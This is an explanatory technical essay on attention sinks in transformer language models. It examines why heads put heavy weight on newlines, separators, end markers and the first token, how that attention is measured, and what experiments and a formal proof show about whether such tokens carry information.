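# Why language models attend heavily to formatting tokens, and what that attention does

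## Attention weights, formatting tokens and the question of use

A transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models, uses attention to carry information from one place in a text to another. For each position in the text, attention assigns a weight to every earlier position. Researchers often plot these weights as a heat map to see which parts of the input a model uses. Much of the weight, sometimes most of it, falls on tokens with no factual content, such as the marker at the start of the text, full stops, line breaks and the separators in a chat template. A short question-answering prompt shows why this is puzzling.

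```
The key is in the shed.
Where is the key? Answer:
```

A competent model continues with "shed". Suppose we inspect one attention head (one of the many small units that do the weighting) at the final colon, where the model has to produce its answer. The head gives 0.80 of its weight to the newline after the first sentence, 0.05 to "shed", and small amounts to the other tokens. The newline therefore gets sixteen times as much weight as the word that answers the question. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is common.

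The heat map would look the same under two different explanations. This head may have no function on this prompt and put its weight on the newline by default. Or the vector at the newline may already contain information from the sentence before it, including "shed", and the head may copy the answer from there.

The difference matters because people act on attention weights. Interpretability researchers often assume, without arguing for it, that tokens receiving a large share of attention are functionally important, as Cunningham and Muça Cirone observe in *Contribution Weights* (2026). Engineers make the same assumption when they save memory on long texts by discarding the tokens that have received little attention so far. Dangal and Shakya question this practice in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026). If a line break can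 receive 0.80 of a head's weight for reasons unrelated to the answer, neither practice is safe without further checks.

### How a head reads earlier positions

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. A plausible cut of the prompt gives fifteen of them: six words, a full stop, a newline, four more words, a question mark, "Answer" and a colon. (Tokenizers differ. Some fuse the full stop and the newline into a single token, so even "the attention on the newline" can depend on the model.)

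The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. GPT-2, an early and much-studied model, adds a second vector that encodes the token's position (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025, *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*). Other models encode position later, when they compare tokens. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which reads it and adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. A token's hidden state after a given layer is the content of the residual stream at that token's position.

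Two kinds of layer write to the residual stream. Feed-forward layers process each position separately, while attention layers move information between positions. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the residual stream as running vertically through the layers and attention as running horizontally across the text. Each attention layer contains several heads that operate in parallel. The smallest GPT-2 has twelve layers of twelve heads, so it produces 144 attention maps for our prompt.

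A head computes three vectors from the residual stream at each position, by means of three learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. To work out what the colon should receive, the head takes the dot product of the colon's query with the key at every position up to and including the colon itself. Each product is a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. For a position $i$ and the positions $j$ up to it:

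$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{n \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_n / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} = 1$$

Here $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the query, key and value vectors, $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. A final matrix maps the weighted sum back to the size of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the stream at position $i$. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the colon into a probability that each token in its vocabulary, including "shed", comes next.

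The exponential turns modest differences in score into large differences in weight. A sixteen-to-one ratio between the weights of the newline and "shed" needs a gap of only about 2.8 between their scaled scores. The weights depend only on differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes none of them. A weight of 0.80 therefore means that the newline outscored the other tokens, not necessarily that it matched the query well. A score can also be high without any match to the query. Kamoda and colleagues split the score in GPT-2's first layer into one part that compares the current position with an earlier one and another that depends on the earlier position alone. Where the second part is large enough, a token receives weight whatever the query is.

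A head computes its attention weights without using the value vectors. Elhage and colleagues conclude that where a head moves information from is separable from what information it moves, and they analyse the two as separate circuits, query-key and output-value. An attention map shows only where the information comes from. A weight of 0.80 on the newline means that the head multiplies the newline's value vector by 0.80, and that vector may be long, short or close to zero.

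### What counts as a formatting token

Formatting tokens mark the structure of a text rather than stating its content. They include start and end markers, punctuation, newlines, separators and the role markers of a chat template. Content tokens, such as "key" and "shed" in the example, have a meaning of their own that bears on the task. Formatting tokens are prominent among attention sinks, which are positions that receive far more attention than their content would explain. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers*, by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), lists as sinks the special markers of older models such as BERT, and the first token and strong delimiters in today's generative models. It also lists "weak-semantic tokens", which are harder to classify as either formatting or content.

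Linguists call articles and prepositions function words and contrast them with nouns, verbs and adjectives. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) follows this division and keeps punctuation as a separate category. Dangal and Shakya instead put three articles, ten prepositions and six punctuation marks into a single class of "function tokens". The grouping has some basis, since all of these tokens are short, frequent and grammatical, but a preposition can also state content. For example, "the key is *under* the shed" and "the key is *in* the shed" give different locations. A result for function tokens as a class is therefore weaker evidence about full stops and newlines than it may appear.

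The word "not" is even harder to classify by how models respond to it. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), a catalogue of labelled internal features, includes a feature labelled for sentence and phrase boundaries that responds to full stops but also to the fragments " of", " un" and " Not". Whatever that feature tracks, "not" is a content token by the definition above, however short and common it is, because "The key is not in the shed" calls for a different answer from the original sentence.

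Punctuation can also carry meaning. If a question mark replaces the full stop in the example, the words no longer assert anything about the key. *A Generative Model for Punctuation in Dependency Trees* (2019) lists expressing propositional attitude, roughly the writer's stance towards what the sentence states, among the functions of punctuation. The point in "3.5" is part of a number, and in Python a newline ordinarily ends a statement. It therefore makes more sense to classify each occurrence of a token than to classify the whole vocabulary in advance. The newline in our prompt is easy to classify as formatting because the two sentences it separates would mean the same on one line.

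### The token and the hidden state at its position

All of this concerns the token itself, not the hidden state at its position. Confusing the two is probably the easiest mistake to make when reading an attention map.

A newline's initial embedding is the same vector in a recipe as in a contract. *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes such an embedding as free of context. After the first attention layer, the vector at the newline's position depends on the text before it, because attention heads have added information from earlier tokens. Elhage and colleagues prefer the term "residual stream" to "embedding" partly because they believe that some of the vector at a position is often reserved for information about other tokens.

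The newline could come to hold the answer through an earlier head. Suppose a head at the newline in layer 3 attends to "shed" and adds a version of its value vector to the newline's stream, where it remains as later layers add to the stream. In layer 9, a head at the colon attends to the newline, computes a value from the stream's current contents, and copies it to the colon. "Shed" has then reached the colon in two hops, the second of which looks like attention to a line break on the layer 9 map. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a head can draw on earlier positions' streams only as they stand at its own depth, so anything the colon is to find at the newline in layer 9 must have arrived there in a lower layer.

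Position also limits what a token can store. In these models each token can draw only on itself and what precedes it, so the newline can hold information from the first sentence but nothing about the question, which comes later. The question mark, "Answer" and the final colon can draw on the question as well. Although a colon does not mean "shed", the final colon's state must contain what the model needs to produce that word, at least by the last layer, because the model takes its prediction from there.

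He et al. propose a model in which the last third of the layers take their value vectors from a table indexed only by the token. In those layers, a newline has the same value vector in every document, so attending to it cannot retrieve information about the preceding sentence. A standard transformer computes values from the residual stream, so a newline's value vector can carry that information. Whether it does has to be checked for each head in each model.

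### Four questions about one newline

Someone who wants to know what the attention on the newline amounts to has four things to ask.

1. How much attention does it receive?
2. How much does it contribute to the output?
3. What does its hidden state hold?
4. What changes when someone intervenes on it?

We can answer the first question by reading the attention weights, once we specify which heads, layers and querying positions count. With 144 maps to choose from, "the model attends to the newline" is too vague without those details. The weights alone don't answer the second question, because a token's contribution also depends on its value vector. Suppose the newline has a weight of 0.80 and a value vector of length 0.1, while "shed" has a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of length 4. The newline then contributes a vector of length 0.08 and "shed" contributes one of length 0.20, which is 2.5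 times as long even though "shed" has a sixteenth of the weight.

A large contribution also would not show what the hidden state holds. The newline's value vector might be large but the same after every sentence, in which case the head adds a constant that carries no information about sheds. Conversely, a researcher may be able to recover "shed" from the state at the newline even though no later head reads it from that position.

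Interventions give the most direct evidence of whether a model uses a token, but they are easy to over-interpret. The simplest is to delete the token and see whether the probability of the answer changes. If it does not, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the token has no influence, but that seems too quick. The newline may have carried a copy of "shed" that the model normally reads, and once the copy is gone, the model may use the original a few tokens earlier instead. A change in the probability is also ambiguous. Deleting the newline moves every later token up by one position, and the 0.80 of attention weight it received must go to other tokens, because the weights must still sum to 1. Either effect could change the probability even if the newline carried no information. A token can also matter a great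 deal when the colon barely attends to it. Without "shed" in the first sentence, the model has no answer to find, whichever route the information takes.

"The model uses the newline" could mean two things. The stronger meaning is that the newline's state holds information about the text, later heads read it there, and the answer would change if that information were different. The weaker meaning is that the model needs a newline, or some similar token, to take up attention weight that would otherwise fall on words and disturb the output. An attention map cannot distinguish these, and what is true of one model may not be true of another. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, tested three models on prompts much like this one and found sharp differences in how far each relied on the states at full stops and question marks. Models that process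 images along with text also vary in how they use certain image patches that take up attention much as a newline does. In four of the models that Zhang, Martin and colleagues examined in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026), such patches pass on almost nothing, but in the Gemma-4 family they dominate the attention output of their layers.

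## Which formatting tokens receive the attention, and how it is measured

The 0.80 on the newline was a single weight, from one head at one position. A claim about what a model attends to combines a great many such weights, and different ways of combining them can give opposite answers. The usual summary is attention mass. For a group of tokens $S$, it is the weight that the group receives, averaged over a stated set of querying positions $Q$ and a stated set of heads $H$:

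$$M(S) = \frac{1}{|H|\,|Q|} \sum_{h \in H} \sum_{i \in Q} \sum_{j \in S} a^{(h)}_{ij}$$

The formula sums over the receiving tokens and averages over the querying ones. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) do the same in *What Does BERT Look At?* when a tokenizer splits a word into pieces. They sum the attention going to the pieces and average the attention coming from them, so that the attention from each word still totals 1.

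A group's mass is the sum of the attention its tokens receive, so a larger group tends to have more. Suppose the colon in the shed prompt gives 0.30 of its attention to the newline and 0.05 to each of ten words. The words together receive 0.50, but the newline receives six times as much as any one word. One person could report from this head that the model attends mainly to words, and another that it attends mainly to the newline.

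The choice of querying positions matters too, because in a left-to-right model more positions can attend to early tokens than to late ones. Suppose a head spreads its weight evenly over every token it can attend to. The first token, "The", receives 1 from itself, 1/2 from the second token and so on down to 1/15 from the final colon, for a total of 3.32. The colon receives only 1/15, from itself, so "The" gets about fifty times as much even though the head favors neither token. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, reduce this bias by dividing each token's total by the number of positions that can attend to it. "The" then scores about three times as high as the colon. Some bias remains because early positions divide their weight among fewer tokens.

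Averaging over heads can also mislead. A token with an average mass of 0.40 over twelve heads may receive 0.40 from each, or 0.80 from six and nothing from the other six. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that attention to the most attended tokens in LLaMA2-7B varies between 20% and 95% across heads and tokens, so the average may describe few of the heads. Gu and colleagues instead measure the share of heads, across all layers, in which a token's mean weight exceeds 0.3. This share is 100% for twelve heads at 0.40, 50% for six heads at 0.80 and six at zero, and zero for twelve heads at 0.29.

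### How much attention makes a sink

The survey by Su and colleagues offers a formal threshold. In a text of $L$ tokens, let $\hat{A}_j$ be the total weight that token $j$ receives from all positions in one head. The token is an attention sink if

$$\hat{A}_j > \tau\,\mu, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} \hat{A}_k$$

where $\tau$ is a large number. Su and colleagues give 1000 as an example, which they take from An and colleagues.

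No token in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer can meet this threshold. The attention weights from each of the $L$ positions sum to 1, so the mean $\mu$ is always 1 and a token needs a total above 1000, but it can receive at most 1 from each position. In the shed prompt, the newline's total cannot exceed 8. An and colleagues used texts of 2,048 tokens, where the first token needs an average weight of about 0.49 and no token after position 1,048 can meet the threshold. They apply the same multiple to activations, and it seems better suited to those because they have no such ceiling.

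Gu and colleagues concede that there is no principled way to choose a cut-off. They chose 0.3 because it is strict and fairly insensitive to text length, and they recommend comparing models at a fixed length, such as 64 tokens, because the measure tends to fall as texts get longer. The exact value may not matter much, since *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) finds the same overall trends in its main comparisons with cut-offs from 0.2 to 0.5. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) uses a different threshold, which excludes at least 96% of tokens and so allows at most two or three sinks in a 64-token sequence. Sinks are therefore rare in that study partly because of the threshold.

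Defining the sink by its position requires no threshold but can miss it entirely. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) examines an image generator in which the first position receives the most attention less than 0.1% of the time.

### Whether a sink must be uninformative

Su and colleagues consider a token a sink only if it receives high attention despite its limited "semantic or task-specific contribution", but their formula leaves out the condition about contribution.

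That phrase combines two different requirements: that a token has little meaning of its own, and that it contributes little to the task. The vocabulary is enough to show that a newline meets the first, but a researcher has to measure its contribution in a particular model and on a particular prompt. If a low contribution is part of the definition, then the claim that sinks contribute little cannot be false. A newline that took 0.80 of the weight and delivered "shed" to the colon ought to count as a counterexample, but under this definition it would no longer be a sink.

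So the condition builds the conclusion into the definition, at least where it covers contribution. In practice, Su and colleagues mostly apply it by token type. Yet they describe two of the sinks on their list, BERT's [CLS] and [SEP] markers, as "global semantic aggregators", which is hard to reconcile with carrying no information. The two descriptions are consistent if "uninformative" refers only to the token's own meaning and not to the hidden state at its position.

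### BERT and its separator

The pattern predates the term "attention sink". Clark and colleagues studied BERT, a model in which every position can attend to the whole text, including later tokens. BERT is trained to fill in hidden words and to judge whether the second half of an input followed the first in the original text. Each input has a [CLS] marker at the start and a [SEP] marker after each half.

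"What Does BERT Look At?" (Clark et al., 2019) measured attention in all 144 heads of BERT-base on 1,000 random Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens. In layers 6 to 10, over half of the attention went to [SEP]. The two [SEP] tokens in a 128-token segment would receive about 1/64 of the attention if it were spread evenly, so they received more than thirty times that share. Early heads attended heavily to [CLS], middle heads to [SEP], and deep heads to full stops and commas.

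Clark and colleagues reasoned that if [SEP] collects information about its segment for other heads to read, heads at [SEP] should attend broadly over the segment. Instead, those heads gave more than 90% of their weight to [SEP] itself and the other [SEP]. This is good evidence against the idea but doesn't rule it out, because the remaining weight, up to 10% in each of many heads, could still carry some information from the segment. The [CLS] marker behaved differently, so a result about one formatting token need not hold for another, even within one model. In the last layer, attention from [CLS] had an entropy of 3.89 nats, as broad as an even spread over about 49 tokens. This breadth makes sense because training uses the state at [CLS] to judge whether the two segments belong together.

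Another possible explanation comes from head 10 of layer 8, which has a known function. In this head, direct objects attend to their verbs with an accuracy of 86.8%, compared with 40.0% for the best guess from distance alone. Words that are not nouns cannot be direct objects, and they mostly attend to [SEP] in this head. Clark and colleagues speculated that attention to [SEP] serves as a "no-op", a default for when a head's function does not apply to the current word.

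They then tested the idea with gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in each attention weight would change BERT's error at filling in hidden words. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the gradients for that attention become very small, so attending slightly more or less to [SEP] makes little difference to the output.

How far this supports the no-op reading depends on what the gradient measures. A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so the gradient for one weight is

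$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_{ij}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial\, \text{output}_i} \cdot v_j$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the error. A small result means that the value vector at [SEP] is short or points in a direction that hardly affects the error. That fits a no-op well. But the test concerns tiny changes to one weight with all the others fixed. If a head could no longer attend to [SEP], half of its weight would have to go to other tokens, and the gradient gives no estimate of the damage. The evidence shows that small adjustments to this attention hardly matter, which is weaker than showing that BERT could do without it.

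### Decoder models and the first token

Most of today's generative models are decoders, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. These models attend most to the first token. Gu and colleagues applied their head-counting measure to four open models released between 2019 and 2024. The table gives the percentage of heads in which the first token's mean attention weight exceeds 0.3.

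| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0 | 70.3 | 62.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5 | 90.1 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0 | 91.2 | 0.0 |

The random sequences cast further doubt on the requirement that a sink be uninformative. Their first token can be any item in the vocabulary, including a noun or part of a number, and it still dominates the attention in most heads. Being first evidently attracts attention more than lacking meaning does.

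In three of the models, the first token no longer receives extra attention when the input is a single token repeated. Gu and colleagues prove that if a model encodes position only when it compares tokens, identical tokens repeated from the start of the input have identical hidden states, so no position stands out. GPT-2 instead adds a position vector to each token's embedding, which probably explains why its first token keeps most of its extra attention.

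Gu and colleagues found negligible differences in first-token dominance across 17 domains of the Pile, a large collection of training documents. The dominance appears even in a model with only 14 million parameters. Training a model to chat usually changes first-token dominance little, although the figure for Mistral-7B falls from 97.5% to 88.3%. These percentages may not carry over to newer designs, some of which aim to suppress sinks. According to Su and colleagues, GPT-OSS adds a learned term that absorbs unused attention, and Qwen3-Next can scale down a head's output.

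Delimiters receive the second most attention. An and colleagues ran 100 texts of 2,048 tokens through LLaMA2-7B and found that the most attended positions were at the start and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. These positions usually also have abnormally large activations. Su and colleagues also list newlines among the heavily attended tokens. The measure itself may partly explain why early delimiters feature so prominently. It adds up the attention a token receives from all later positions, which favours early tokens, and the threshold of 1000 excludes the last thousand tokens of a 2,048-token text.

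Which tokens receive the attention also depends on the layer. In LLaMA2-7B, the first two layers attend mainly to recent tokens, and the concentration on the first token appears in the layers above. An and colleagues report that by the final layer, some heads have no extreme positions left. In a real model of this family, the 0.80 in the shed example would therefore more likely fall on the start of the text than on the newline, though which of them received it could vary between heads.

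### Translation and the end marker

In a translation model, by contrast, the decoder attends to a separate source sentence that is fully visible at every step, so early source tokens have no built-in advantage. Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, measured this cross-attention in the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, Meta's model for 200 languages. They used 1,000 English sentences with translations into Swahili, Kikuyu, Somali and Luo, and summed the attention over all layers, heads and steps.

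The marker at the end of the source sentence received about 83% of the attention on average. Content tokens together received about 12%, punctuation 3% and language tags 2%. The sentences averaged 22.4 tokens, so a typical content token received roughly 0.6%, less than a hundredth of the marker's share. In a smaller run with German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi, the combined share for content tokens was 17% to 20%.

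The 83% and 12% are averages from the paper's results table, and the second set of languages shows a similar pattern. Elsewhere, the paper gives 30% to 35% for content tokens and 40% to 45% for the language tag, but the table contradicts those ranges and is the better guide.

Mutisya and Mugane present the 83% and 12% in a section headed "Conceptual", although the figures agree with their measurements. They don't label their causal explanation as conceptual, but they did not test it with an experiment. They propose that the decoder attends to the end marker by default when no source word is relevant, because the marker occurs in every sentence. However, the source-language tag also occurs in every sentence and receives only about 2% of the attention. They suggest that the end marker receives more because its final position makes it a natural boundary, but they did not test this either.

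To correct for this, they delete the attention to all non-content tokens and rescale the rest to sum to 1. A score of how evenly attention is spread then rises from 36.7% to 70.7%. But removing a token that holds five-sixths of the weight would raise this score almost regardless of how the remaining weight was distributed, so the increase does not show that the filtered weights are closer to what the model uses. The filter is also justified only if attention to the end marker retrieves nothing of interest, yet in a bidirectional encoder the state at that marker can draw on the entire source sentence.

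### A property of the text or of the model

If attention to a token depended mainly on a model's habits, different models reading the same document should disagree about which tokens deserve it. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, tested this on 67 open models, from 0.27 to 117 billion parameters, and 850 documents. They define a token's marginal attention in one head as

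$$m^{(h)}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a^{(h)}_{ij}\,\lVert W_O^{(h)} v^{(h)}_j \rVert$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens and $W_O^{(h)}$ is the head's final matrix. The last factor is the length of what the head would write from that position at full weight. Summing over heads gives a profile over the tokens of a document, and summing over tokens gives a profile over the heads of a model.

Before comparing token profiles, the researchers mapped them onto characters, because the models use different tokenizers, and removed the average effect of position. They then computed rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Each model's ranking correlated at 0.87 with the consensus of the others on the same document, but at only 0.02 when the consensus came from a different document, so which tokens rank high depends largely on the text. The division of attention among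 heads was nearly the same from one half of the documents to the other (0.99) and much less alike between models of different architecture (0.37, after grouping heads by depth), so it depends on the model.

This result does not cover the first-token sink, because removing the effect of position removes most of the attention that the start of a text receives for being the start. Ranks also leave out how much attention each token receives, so two models can rank the tokens identically while one puts ten times as much attention on the newline as the other.

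Deleting punctuation and whitespace left the agreement between models almost unchanged, at 0.873, so delimiters do not produce it. Comparing punctuation alone gave 0.865, so models also agree on which punctuation marks in a document get more attention. Part of that agreement may come from a general preference, such as for full stops over commas, but it still counts against the idea that models spread spare attention over punctuation arbitrarily. Agreement on whitespace alone was lower, at 0.734, but that comparison used only 2.3% of the characters. The documents were mostly in English, and the models read at most 2,048 tokens of each.

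Maiorca and colleagues also compared attention with influence, which is how much a model's output scores change in response to a small change in a token's input vector. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the two rankings of tokens correlated at 0.64 over 85 documents, or 0.53 with plain attention weights. Attention averaged over every head and position is therefore a moderate guide to which input tokens matter, but a poorer one when a token relays information from an earlier token. If the newline passes information from "shed" to the colon, this measure assigns the influence to "shed", where the information entered, even though the colon's attention falls on the newline.

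Results from models without attention support the view that the ranking comes from the text. In four Mamba models, which process text through a running state, token influence correlated with the transformers' consensus attention at 0.42 to 0.47. The correlation was 0.50 for the one transformer in that comparison.

A head's attention profile can be stable across documents and still be unsuitable for a given purpose. To save memory, Maiorca and colleagues gave each head of Qwen3-8B a fixed share of the tokens kept, based on its attention profile. They computed one set of shares from attention during the model's first reading of a document, and another from attention during a second pass in which it repeats the document. Both kinds of profile vary little between documents. With memory cut to a quarter, the model scored 94.8 on a set of long-text tasks using the shares from the second pass, but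 61.1 using those from the first reading. Without compression, it scored 95.4.

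## Why softmax attention needs a place to put unused weight

Clark and colleagues guessed that a BERT head attends to [SEP] when its function does not apply to the current word. Later researchers developed this guess into an argument about softmax attention in general. It has four premises:

1. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so a head cannot attend to nothing.
2. At many positions, the text contains nothing relevant to the head's function.
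3. At those positions, the model predicts best if the head adds little to the residual stream.
4. A head can add little by attending to a position that is always visible and has a small value vector.

If all four hold, training should push heads to put their spare weight on such a position. For example, a head that matches closing brackets to opening ones has no bracket to match at the final colon of the shed prompt, but its weights there must still sum to 1. Suppose the words have value vectors of length 4 and the newline has one of length 0.1. The head's output then has a length of at most 0.14 with 0.99 of the weight on the newline, compared with 4 if all the weight is on one word.

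By this argument, a noun could take the unused weight just as well as a formatting token, if every later token could attend to the noun and its value vector were small.

### Whether the sum causes the sink

Softmax makes the weights sum to 1. To test whether this constraint causes sinks, Gu and colleagues trained models of about 60 million parameters with different attention functions. With softmax, the first token's mean weight exceeded 0.3 in 18.2% of heads. With a sigmoid, which converts each score to a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others, the figure fell to 0.4%. When they divided the sigmoid values by their sum, it rose to 30.2%. The two sigmoid models differ only in that division, so the result is strong evidence that normalisation contributes to sinks, at least in models of this size.

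### Heads with nothing to do

The best-known example of a head that is active only on some text is in Llama 2-7B. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, found that this head is active on code from GitHub, where its attention patterns vary, and dormant on text from Wikipedia, where it puts its weight on the first token. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the start marker, which had the smallest value vector in their example. Because apostrophes are rare, this head is idle most of the time.

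The number of idle heads is harder to estimate. Barbero and colleagues found that 78% of heads in Llama 3.1 405B gave the start marker an average weight above 0.8. These heads are not necessarily idle, because a word with a long value vector can contribute more to a head's output than the marker does, even with a small share of the weight.

A more direct approach is to vary how much of a text is worth attending to. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) did this by training models of about a million parameters on sequences in which a pattern repeats but random symbols replace part of it. The first token received 9.5% of the attention when 15% of the symbols were random, and 43.8% when half were. The comparison is only suggestive, because these were single runs used to choose a setting, and three later runs with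 half the symbols random ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%.

Their test of the training objective gives stronger evidence. Models that had to predict every next symbol gave the first token 31.6% of their attention on average, while models that had to predict only the answer to a final question gave it 4.9%, with little variation between runs. This fits the argument, since a head needs to avoid disturbing the output only where training scores it. But the architecture matters too, because the sink disappeared in the sigmoid experiment, which changed only the architecture. Rizwan and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the objective produces the sink and the architecture does not.

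### Why it helps to add little

Guo and colleagues built an artificial task to study what a dormant head avoids. The text uses 64 different characters. After most of them, the next character depends only on the current one, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. After a trigger character ("t", "e" or a space), the next character is a copy of the one before the trigger. A one-layer transformer with a single head learned to use the head for copying and the rest of the model for the other predictions. When the researchers set the head's output to zero, the model copied worse than chance, but its predictions after ordinary characters did not get worse. At those characters, the head attends to the start marker, whose value vector is the smallest in the sequence.

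In this task, the feed-forward layer already predicts ordinary characters correctly, so anything the head read from the text could only disturb those predictions. In a large model, many heads contribute to each prediction, so no one can tell as clearly when a head's contribution is unneeded.

The marker's high score and small value vector also reinforce each other during training. Because the value vector is small, the marker can take weight with little effect on the output, so training raises its score. With more weight on the marker, whatever in its value vector still disturbs predictions does more harm, so training shrinks it further. Guo and colleagues tracked the training of OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, and saw the value vector shrink as their theory predicts. Their evidence that the marker's score grows at the predicted rate was inconclusive.

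Strictly, the head does not have to add nothing. In the artificial task, adding the same number to every character's score leaves the predictions unchanged, so a constant is as harmless as zero. In a deeper model, later layers could learn to allow for a constant. Su and colleagues report measurements in which the sink tokens' contribution to a head's output is nearly the same at every querying position, and they describe sinks as implicit biases for that reason. A better statement of the premise is that an idle head should add nothing that varies with the text. (Whether the constant itself does useful work is a separate matter, which depends on what heads write.)

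### Whether adding little requires a sink

A head could also add little by spreading its weight over many tokens. If 100 value vectors of length 4 point in unrelated directions, their average has a length of about 0.4. For the fifteen tokens of the shed prompt, that length would be about 1.0. Spreading the weight therefore works poorly in short texts and in any text whose value vectors share a direction.

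In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested how a head learns to output zero. They trained a single attention head on random vectors to output zero for flagged vectors and copy the rest. In their runs, the head learned to make flagged vectors attend to one token with a value vector near zero, rather than making several value vectors cancel.

They also proved how small that value vector has to be. Suppose a head gives position $s$ at least $1-\epsilon$ of its weight, its output has a length of at most $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$. Then

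$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

If no value vector is longer than 4 and the head's output is no longer than 0.1, a sink with a weight of 0.99 can have a value vector at most 0.14 long. With a weight of 0.80, as on the newline in the shed prompt, the sink's value vector can be as long as 1.1, because the other tokens have enough weight to cancel some of it. We can therefore infer little about the length of the sink's value vector from a weight of 0.80, even if we know the head is idle.

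An experiment by Gu and colleagues shows that attention sinks tend to form at positions with small value vectors. They gave each head an extra position outside the text, with a learned key and a fixed value vector. When the value vector was zero, 73.3% of heads used the extra position as a sink and none used the first token. When it had length 20 along one coordinate, only 1.5% used the extra position and 25.9% used the first token. Fewer heads used the extra position in the second case, evidently because attending to it would have added a nonzero vector to their output.

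Which tokens are visible also affects where a sink forms, though less predictably. Gu and colleagues trained models in which each token could see only a fixed number of preceding tokens. The first token of the text served as the sink while it was in view. Once it dropped out of view, the oldest visible token typically did not replace it, and models with short windows formed no sink at all. A simple version of the argument that heads need somewhere to put unused weight would imply that another token should have become the sink.

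### A task for which a sink is necessary

These experiments show what training tends to produce, but not whether a softmax model could learn the same behaviour without a sink. Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that for one task it could not.

The input is a sequence of vectors $x_1, \dots, x_L$. The first is a start marker with no content. One later position $j$, chosen at random, holds a trigger, and the remaining positions hold ordinary tokens. Labels in each vector indicate which kind of token it is, and the content of the trigger and the ordinary tokens consists of random numbers from a continuous range. The model has to output

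$$y_i = 0 \ \text{ for } i \ne j, \qquad y_j = \frac{1}{j-1}\sum_{k=2}^{j} x_k$$

When it reaches the trigger, it outputs the average of everything after the marker, up to and including the trigger. It outputs nothing at any other position. This simplifies the apostrophe head by replacing retrieval with averaging.

The theorem applies to a single layer of softmax attention. If the worst-case error is small enough, the start marker receives almost all the weight at every non-trigger position. More exactly, for any $\epsilon, \delta > 0$ there is an error level $\eta$ such that, in every model with worst-case error at most $\eta$, the marker receives weight at least $1-\epsilon$ at all those positions with probability at least $1-\delta$.

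The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at some non-trigger position, the model regularly gives an ordinary token a weight of at least 0.1. The output there must be close to zero. In a long sequence, several value vectors might cancel, so Ran-Milo moves to short sequences. Removing tokens can only raise the weights of those that remain, and the output must still be close to zero, so the ordinary token's own value vector must be close to zero.

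This has to hold for a range of possible contents, including two tokens, $z$ and $z'$, that differ in only one number. If that number differs by 0.4, then placing each token in turn between the start marker and the trigger should give outputs at the trigger that differ by 0.2, because the model must average two tokens. But the value vectors of $z$ and $z'$ are both close to zero, so they cannot produce that difference. The trigger's own value vector cannot produce it either, because it contributes only along one fixed direction, and Ran-Milo chooses the number in which $z$ and $z'$ differ so that this direction does not cover it.

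The contradiction arises because the head uses the same value matrix in both situations. If it must sometimes read ordinary tokens, it cannot also make them contribute nothing, so it needs another position that does contribute nothing. The start marker can attend only to itself, and the correct output there is also zero, so any accurate model must give the marker a value vector close to zero. The theorem then shows that the model must put its unused attention on the marker.

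For models with several layers, the result is much weaker. It shows only that when the trigger is at position 3 or later, the start marker almost always receives nearly all the weight at one or more non-trigger positions in at least one layer. In experiments with 16-token sequences, single-layer models put nearly all their weight on the marker at every non-trigger position, but at least one head in a four-layer model with four heads per layer gave it almost none.

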